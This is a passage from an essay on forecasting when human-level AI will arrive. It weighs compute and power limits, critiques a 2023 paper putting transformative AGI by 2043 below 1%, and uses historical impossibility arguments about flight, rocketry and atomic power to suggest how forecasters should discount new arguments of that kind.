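Taken literally, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would reduce the 10^29 FLOP to 10^17, which a single H100 can do in under two minutes. At the top of the range, the training would take a tenth of a second. It is hard to believe any method could achieve so much with so little computation. The lower end, about 28 hours on one chip, is less extreme but still far beyond anything researchers know how to do. The starting gap is also doubtful. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three.

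A much smaller software gain would still matter a great deal, because three orders of magnitude is more than all the improvement Forethought expects from the current kind of chip.

### How a limit becomes a delay

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some capability needs 1,000 times as much computation as developers can use today. If the available computation grows by a factor g each year, and better algorithms divide the amount needed by a factor a each year, the wait in years is

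t = ln 1000 / (ln g + ln a).

The table compares three growth rates. The last is the rate at which AI chips' computation per watt improved between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it shows roughly what would happen if data centres got no additional power. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is an assumption.

| Yearly growth in computation | Wait without better algorithms | Wait if algorithms improve threefold a year |
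|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (chip sales in 2023) | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (chip sales since 2024) | 7.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.28-fold (no additional power) | 28 years | 5.1 years |

The slowdown in chip sales delays the capability by more than three and a half years without better algorithms, and by about one year with them. The one-year estimate is probably too low, because researchers need computation to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow their work too. AI systems that do research could shorten the delay.

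*Slowdown After 2028*, a more pessimistic forum post, projects that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The arithmetic is right if algorithms don't improve, since dividing ln g by three or four then multiplies the wait by the same number, but that assumption is the projection's weak point.

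Large sites also take longer to build than small ones. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* contrasts the first Colossus data centre, which xAI finished in 122 days, with Meta's planned Hyperion site of more than 1.5 gigawatts, which will take four to five years. A company building at that scale must commit the money long before it knows how good its next models will be.

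### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and what companies built

In 2024 Epoch AI calculated how large a training run each physical limit, such as power or chip supply, would allow by 2030. It concluded that training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until then, although many people at the time expected power or chips to stop the growth of AI within a few years. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest constraint, followed by chip production.

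| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Signal delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The forecast has held up well so far. It was for single campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and Colossus 2 had nearly reached the bottom of that range by September 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading AI machines had been doubling every nine months. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

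The forecast for total power also looks about right. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, a path that passes 8 gigawatts in mid-2026. By July 2026 AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In a later forecast, Epoch AI assumed that the United States had half of the world total. If so, American capacity was at least slightly ahead of the path.

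The study estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. The world had just over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If one company could get a fifth of the world's chips and use 80% of them for training, as the study assumed, the world would need about 125 million. The stock would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach that by January 2030. At 2.5-fold a year it would reach nearly 600 million, so chip sales could slow considerably without making such a run impossible.

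The sizes of training runs are harder to check because companies seldom publish them. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much training computation as GPT-4, released a little over two years earlier. That is almost exactly fourfold growth a year. None of this fits well with Dettmers's claim that scaling is nearly over, though his deadline has not passed.

Money may now be a tighter limit than the study assumed. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI projected in June that five of them would soon be spending more on capital projects than their businesses bring in, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes continued growth as likely, but lists a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and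 shortages of chips or energy.

### A forecast built on physical limits

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the most detailed attempt to turn such limits into a probability. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both writers considered AGI possible and likely to come eventually, and Sanders was working at OpenAI.

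"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. These tasks include physical work, so this is a much higher standard than human-level AI. The paper divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

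| Step by 2043 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Much closer, but no machine does the full range of work |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% | Partly met for intellectual skills |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Cost per task has fallen fast |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Slow progress |
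| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | Fast growth, with shortages |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Open |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Open |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Open |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Open |

The probabilities of all the steps multiply to 0.4%. The probabilities of the two physical steps, running cost and the supply of chips and power, multiply to about 7%. If both physical steps were certain, the total would rise to 5.4%.

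Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose 16% for running cost largely because they think the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, though they allow that AGI might need 10,000 times more or less. They also expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Over four years of continuous use, at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid, the chip and its electricity cost about a dollar an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 is probably enough, 2024 hardware already met the cost target, even at a tenth of its rated speed. A machine that needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would have cost $100,000 to $1 million an hour. As with the older arguments about energy, the result depends mainly on how much computation one assumes is required.

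Evidence since 2023 suggests lower costs. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, although agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. Blackwell has also lowered the cost per token. These gains make a 16% chance of a full human equivalent costing less than $25 an hour look too low, though they don't prove it will happen, since nobody has built one.

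### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated an objection to their method, writing that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds". Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but people tend to underestimate how much success at the earlier steps should raise the probability of the later ones.

The error can be large. Suppose that AI is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Each step taken alone then has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true probability is half of 0.9^10 plus half of 0.3^10, which is 17%, almost 30 times higher. A forecaster who used conditional probabilities would get this answer, because after several successes she would be nearly certain that AI is easy and would give each remaining step close to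 a 90% chance.

The two physical steps depend on each other because both become easier if AGI needs little computation. At $1 an hour, running 100 million human equivalents continuously would cost about $880 billion a year, not far above what the largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. At $25 an hour, it would cost $22 trillion. The chance of building enough chips and power stations therefore depends heavily on how far the cost falls below $25 an hour.

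Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did account for dependence. For example, they assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world of 2023, and would face higher risks of war and regulation. This is a reasonable defence, and their 46% is hard to fault if the cost ends up close to $25. But they treat the five possible derailments as nearly independent, although a major war could easily cause a depression. If derailments tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding all of them is higher than if they were independent.

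With more optimistic estimates of 90% for algorithms, 80% for learning, 60% for running cost and 80% for chips and power, and the other six steps unchanged, the total rises only to 8%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that much of the pessimism comes from the robot and derailment steps. The derailment steps alone limit the total to 38%.

Their definition also accounts for much of the low estimate. Human-level AI doesn't require robots or a price of $25 an hour, and a company could build it without enough chips to replace most workers. Leaving out those three steps and keeping the original figures for the other seven gives 9% instead of 0.4%. Also using the more optimistic figures for algorithms and learning gives 27%.

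## How a forecaster should weigh a new impossibility argument

Most forecasters won't have the expertise to check every step of the next argument that physics rules out human-level AI. They can start by asking how often similar arguments have been right. Forecasters call these past cases a reference class. Earlier arguments against machine intelligence are the obvious choice, but many concern a machine nobody has built, so they haven't been settled yet. Impossibility arguments about other technologies provide cases with known outcomes.

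### Three verdicts that failed

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine would increase its weight eightfold, because weight grows with volume, but its wing area only fourfold. Each square metre of wing would then have to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, that a watchmaker would build it, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

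The arithmetic is correct, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. The doubled machine can therefore carry its load by flying 1.4 times as fast, which takes roughly 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. This makes large aircraft harder to build but does not set a maximum size, and petrol engines were quickly becoming lighter.

Newcomb also wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium comes close to that weight but is far too floppy. The Wright brothers got stiffness from the shape of the structure, bracing two cloth-covered wings against each other with struts and wires.

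In another article, published on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, Newcomb asked how an aeroplane could ever land, since it would begin to fall as soon as it slowed down (quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, shows that he did state the main restriction on his calculation, that the builder enlarges the machine without changing its model. But his best-known conclusion covered every "possible combination" of known materials, machinery and forces. Today in Science History traces those words to a book he published in 1906, when the Wrights had been flying for more than two years. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* referred to them in 1911, after Harry Atwood had flown about 2,000 kilometres in stages.

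In 1926, A. W. Bickerton, a chemistry professor, calculated that sending a projectile to the Moon was "basically impossible". To escape the Earth, a projectile needs a speed of seven miles a second. A gram moving that fast has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not even lift itself. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke reprinted the calculation in *Profiles of the Future*, which Arsov (2025) excerpts at length in *Quotes*.

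Both figures are about right. Clarke pointed out that nitroglycerine explodes violently but is not especially rich in energy, and that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more per gram. More importantly, the fuel does not have to escape Earth's gravity, because a rocket burns most of it near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind.

Under the rocket equation, a rocket with exhaust speed v that has to gain speed u must weigh e^(u/v) times as much at lift-off as it does when the fuel runs out. At best, 1,500 calories per gram gives an exhaust speed of about 3.5 kilometres a second. Escape takes 11.3 kilometres a second, so the mass ratio is about 24. Even with Bickerton's explosive, a perfect engine could send one ton away from the Earth for every 24 tons on the launch pad.

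The British Interplanetary Society did a calculation of this kind in the late 1930s, when it designed a ship for a return trip to the Moon (Long 2013). The trip needed total speed changes of more than 16 kilometres a second. The exhaust would travel at less than a quarter of that speed, so the ship had to weigh more than 55 times as much at lift-off as at the end. The society thought it could keep the whole ship under a thousand tons. The design had many faults, but the society treated the energy shortage as a question of how big the ship had to be. A Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959.

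Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, was a far greater authority on his subject than Newcomb or Bickerton on theirs. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Cockcroft and Walton had recently split lithium nuclei with protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, while the proton that caused it carried less than one million. But nuclei repel protons, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, such particles hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. At half a million electronvolts per proton, the experiment would use roughly 30,000 times as much energy as it released.

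In London, the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech. He recalls in *England 1933* (1967) that he was thinking about Rutherford's remark on a walk when the idea of a chain reaction came to him. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those could split two more nuclei, and nobody would have to supply the energy for each hit. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10^24, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The first reactor worked on 2 December 1942.

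Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends Rutherford because he was discussing proton beams and was right about them. It also reports an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford suspected neutrons might work and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous wrong forecast did not reflect what he believed.

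### Three verdicts that held

The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual-motion machines in 1775, decades before physicists stated the conservation of energy. Nobody has built one since. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats impossibility results as a kind of prediction, and uses the impossibility of perpetual motion as its example of a very broad one.

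The French engineer Sadi Carnot found a limit on heat engines in 1824. In modern terms, an engine that takes heat from a source at temperature T1 and gives off waste heat at T2 can turn at most 1 − T2/T1 of the heat into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvins, the limit is 50%.

The proof doesn't depend on how the engine works. Suppose somebody built one that was 60% efficient. From 100 joules of heat, it would produce 60 joules of work and 40 joules of waste heat. An ideal 50% engine running backwards could use 50 joules of that work to take 50 joules of heat from the cold side and return 100 to the hot side. The hot side would then have as much energy as it started with, the cold side would have lost 10 joules, and 10 joules of work would remain. Together, the two engines could power a ship using only heat from the sea, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

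Claude Shannon's 1948 limit on communication, which Bremermann used in his paper, applies to every possible way of encoding a message. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,300 hertz and a signal 3,000 times as strong as the noise can transmit at most about 38,000 bits a second. Modems started at a few hundred bits a second and reached 33,600 in 1996.

Home internet connections then became hundreds of times faster over the same copper wires, because engineers started using much higher frequencies that the telephone system had been filtering out. This was consistent with Shannon's theorem, which gives a higher limit for a wider range of frequencies. Anyone who had used the theorem in 1996 to conclude that copper wires could never carry video would have made the same mistake as Bickerton, even though the theorem is correct.

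### Whether the bound covers every method

All six verdicts used real physics or mathematics. They differ mainly in how many methods the calculation covered.

| Verdict | What the calculation covered | What people did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb on flight | Enlarged copies of one design | Flew faster, with braced wings and lighter engines |
| Bickerton on the Moon | Fuel that has to lift itself all the way | Burned the fuel early and left the exhaust behind |
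| Rutherford on atomic power | Charged particles fired at nuclei | Used neutrons in a chain reaction |
| No perpetual motion | Every machine | Nothing has worked |
| Carnot's limit | Every heat engine | Fuel cells turn fuel into electricity without using heat as a step |
| Shannon's limit | Every code for a given channel | Used a wider channel |

The last two rows show why a forecaster has to check whether a bound applies to the goal or only to one way of reaching it. Carnot's limit is absolute for heat engines, but people can generate electricity without one. Similarly, a limit on simulating nerve cells is relevant to human-level AI only if every way of building it requires simulating nerve cells.

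In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that no theory of a certain kind can have some desired feature. In *No-go theorems* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti analyses such a theorem as a proof that a goal, some physical assumptions and the mathematical framework for expressing them cannot all hold together. The proof doesn't show which of them to give up. Physicists have often given up the goal when they could have questioned the framework.

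Dardashti thinks no-go theorems are most useful as lists of assumptions to try changing, and one of his examples is about symmetry. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time cannot combine, except trivially, with those that relate different kinds of particle. They assumed that symmetries form a Lie algebra, a standard mathematical structure. In the 1970s other physicists tried a broader structure and found supersymmetry, which combines the symmetries of space and time with one that relates different kinds of particle. Nobody has found supersymmetry in nature, so it may not describe anything real, but the theorem had not ruled it out.

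The Lucas–Penrose argument fits this analysis well. Gödel's theorem is correct, but the argument also relies on the questionable assumption that mathematicians can know their own reasoning is consistent.

An impossibility argument can cover every method and still fail, because the physics it relies on can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes his error to radioactivity, a source of heat then unknown. Kelvin also made a more ordinary mistake that mattered at least as much, which was to underestimate how easily heat could move through the Earth's interior. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moves easily there, the same measurements allow an age of billions of years.

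### Forgotten successes and repeated failures

A forecaster can't use these cases to estimate how often impossibility verdicts fail, because people remember the failures more than the correct verdicts. Clarke collected his examples to support a law he had proposed, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Patent examiners have correctly rejected far more perpetual-motion machines than Clarke had examples, but those rejections attract less interest.

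Newcomb's essay was right about one case that is now forgotten. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd. Newcomb correctly sided with the scientists. He also rightly objected to the reasoning "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". The failure of his own argument against flight does not make that reasoning valid.

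Repeated verdicts can also lead a forecaster to count one mistake twice. In 1935 a New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, reported that experts had ruled out a shot at the Moon because it would take just over 15,000 calories per unit of weight. This is practically Bickerton's calculation again, so the professor and the newspaper should count as one failure.

The arguments against AI overlap in the same way. Ten of them tried to rule out human-level AI or to put it many decades away, and each depends on a premise that has turned out to be false or poorly supported. They fall into four families:

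- Krauss, Stiefel and Coggan, and Dettmers all assumed that a machine needs an enormous amount of computation.
- Dreyfus, Fjelland, and Roli and colleagues argued from bodies and living things.
- Landgrebe and Smith, and van Rooij and colleagues, argued that nobody can model or learn human behaviour.
- The Gödel argument and the microtubule theory both come from Penrose's claim that understanding is non-computable.

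After s successes in n cases, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next case succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2). This record has no successes in ten cases, so the formula gives 1/12, or about 8%. If each family counts as one case, it gives 1/6, or about 17%.

Both figures are rough. The count treats the microtubule theory as a failure, although experimenters have not refuted it. It also can't include any confirmed predictions of "never", because no amount of time can confirm one. But each argument is on the list because somebody found a specific weakness in it, not just because its prediction is still open. If a forecaster knows nothing else about a new argument, roughly 10% is a reasonable starting point.

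### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and his co-authors wrote about reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. A report of this kind gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is correct. The reader wants the probability without that assumption, which is

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A unsound) × P(A unsound),

where X is the event and A is the argument. The vertical bar means "given that". If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total comes to just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

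Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to impossibility claims. An argument A that X is impossible shows at most that P(X | A sound) is zero, and X can still happen if A is unsound.

Let X be the arrival of human-level AI by some date, and suppose a forecaster would give it a 60% chance if a new argument against it were unsound. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is both sound and decisive, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion really does exclude X. Then

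P(X) = 0 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

The argument lowers her forecast from 60% to 54%. The table varies both inputs.

| Chance that the argument is sound and decisive | Forecast, if 60% otherwise | Forecast, if 90% otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 54% | 81% |
| 30% | 42% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 90% | 6% | 9% |

A forecaster who starts at 60% would have to be more than 98% sure that an impossibility argument was sound and decisive to go below 1%. Few arguments with several uncertain steps deserve that much confidence. If the argument would show only that AI will take longer, the probability of AI is above zero even if the argument is sound. For example, if that probability is 40% when the argument is sound and 60% otherwise, a 10% chance that the argument is sound gives an overall forecast of 58%.

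The formula also shows why she shouldn't give every argument its own 10% and treat them as independent. Ten such arguments would cut 60% to 21%, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35, even if all ten relied on the same premise. Once someone has found a serious flaw in an argument, its share should fall well below 10%. And if her 60% already allows for unknown obstacles in general, subtracting the full amount for a new one counts part of that doubt twice.

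A forecaster should adjust the starting figure to the details of the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest judging three parts separately: the theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. Their example of a bad model comes from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers understood the nuclear physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common too. They cite a study of two leading journals that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

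In physical arguments about AI, most of the doubt is about the model. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of the physical law. She gives a 20% chance that the requirement is a true minimum, a 50% chance that, if so, the supply limit covers every design, and a 95% chance that the arithmetic is right. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 9.4% chance that the argument holds, close to the figure from the record. She should spend her time on the requirement, because a proof that it was a true minimum would raise the total to 47%, while checking the arithmetic more carefully could raise it to at most 9.9%.

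Putting a number on a dismissal can be informative. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the chain reaction. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said it was a remote possibility. Pressed further, he said 10%, which Rabi did not consider remote. Three years after the Second World War began, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

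### A method for judging AI predictions

Armstrong and his co-authors offer tools for estimating how far to trust a prediction about AI. They first restate the prediction as a claim that evidence could refute, then look for hidden assumptions and compare the claim with whatever evidence exists. They ask how much depends on the author's judgement only after these steps.

Their treatment of Lucas is an example. His conclusion is hard to test because it sets no clear limit on what a machine could do, so they extract a weaker prediction from the intuition behind it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They also identify a hidden assumption, that a real program behaves less like a fallible person than like an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything it can. By 2026 the prediction looks wrong, since language models discuss self-reference well without any special design.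 Lucas might have rejected that version of his argument, which they acknowledge is always a risk.

The testable part of an impossibility argument often rules out very little. One theorem establishes that no problem-solving method outperforms all others in every possible situation. This doesn't rule out general intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a machine could still outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever meet.

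Researchers who examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI are sceptical about expert judgement in this field, because experts improve mainly when they get quick feedback, and nobody gets quick feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. Leaving out dates after 2100, experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and other people's 27, so there was no sign that experts agreed more closely. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away.

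Reputation was no better a guide in the paper's case studies. The founders of AI who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference had more relevant experience than almost anyone alive, and their proposal was careful and well organised. Dreyfus was an outsider with a combative style. A sensible reader at the time would have trusted the founders, but they were badly wrong about how soon machines would use language, and many of Dreyfus's criticisms were right. The paper recommends less confidence in both insiders and outsiders, and does not conclude that outsiders are usually better.

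Their distinction between grind and insight is especially relevant to physical limits. Grind is work that succeeds if enough people and money go into it, such as making transistors smaller. Insight needs a new idea, and its timing is much harder to predict. As an example of a problem that needed insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, then 155 years old, and asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude came twelve years later. Calculations about chips and power stations are forecasts of grind, so they can be quite accurate about hardware and still miss the date of human-level AI by decades in either direction.

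### Optimistic arguments from biology

Optimists have made the same kind of mistake. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not come with it.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a much more careful forecast in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using several biological quantities as guides. The lowest was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10^41. She then projected when somebody could afford each amount, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around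 2050.

This has the same two premises as an impossibility argument, a requirement and a supply, but the supply eventually overtakes the requirement. The figures for the requirement range so widely that, if training computation grows fourfold a year, getting from the lowest to the highest takes 28 years.

Yudkowsky attacked the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI system use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from how much the other consumes. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought computation was no better a measure, because the amount needed depends on algorithms that nobody had yet discovered. He also thought AGI would probably arrive before 2050.

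Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied the same month that he valued Cotra's work mainly for the rough bounds it set, and less for picking a year. This is a good but incomplete answer. If a future computer could meet even the highest biological estimate of the computation needed, it would be hard to argue that lack of hardware was holding AI back. Cotra's method also improves on Moravec's, because it counts the computation needed for training, which is usually the larger obstacle.

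But if the reply is right, the forecast is much less useful for predicting a date, which is what readers wanted from it. In 2022, two years after the forecast, Cotra herself moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Yudkowsky's objection applies equally to pessimists such as Dettmers, who also took an estimate of the brain's computation as the amount a machine would need. Such an estimate can't show when somebody will find the right software, or that less computation would fail.

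### Questions for the next argument

A forecaster can get most of the way to an estimate by asking six questions.

1. **What is the target?** An argument about consciousness or about copying a brain may have no bearing on what a machine can do.
2. **How strong is the conclusion?** Rutherford was right about proton beams, and the newspapers reported a verdict on atomic energy.
3. **Is the requirement a lower bound?** The author has to show that no method could manage with less, which is much harder than measuring what one method uses.
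4. **Does the supply limit cover all designs?** Carnot's proof works for heat engines nobody has thought of, while Newcomb's applied to enlarged copies of one machine.
5. **What would the argument have forbidden in the past?** If an aeroplane can't land because it falls when it slows down, neither can a goose. By 1896 the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had landed his gliders about 2,000 times.
6. **What does it predict, and by when?** Dettmers deserves credit for giving dates that can prove him wrong.

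Highfield's 2026 article on chaos and digital computers is a good test case because its mathematics is sound. Its main target is machine consciousness, so anyone using it against human-level AI would have to add the premise that intelligent behaviour depends on following one exact chaotic course.

The mathematical result holds for any fixed number of digits, but it doesn't cover analogue machines or programs that keep adding random digits. No one has evidence for the extra premise, which would set a standard that even brains fail.

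The fifth question is the most damaging for this extended version. The atmosphere is chaotic, and weather services have simulated it on digital computers since the 1950s. Their forecasts are useful about a week ahead, and forecasters run dozens of slightly different simulations to find out how far to trust each forecast. A simulation can therefore be useful without following the exact course of a chaotic system. The argument also makes no dated prediction that anyone could check, because researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

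A forecaster might be 99% sure of Highfield's mathematics and give the extra premise a 1% chance. That would lower a 60% forecast of human-level AI to 59.4%. His argument could reasonably count for more in a forecast about conscious machines, because nobody knows whether experience depends on exact continuous processes.
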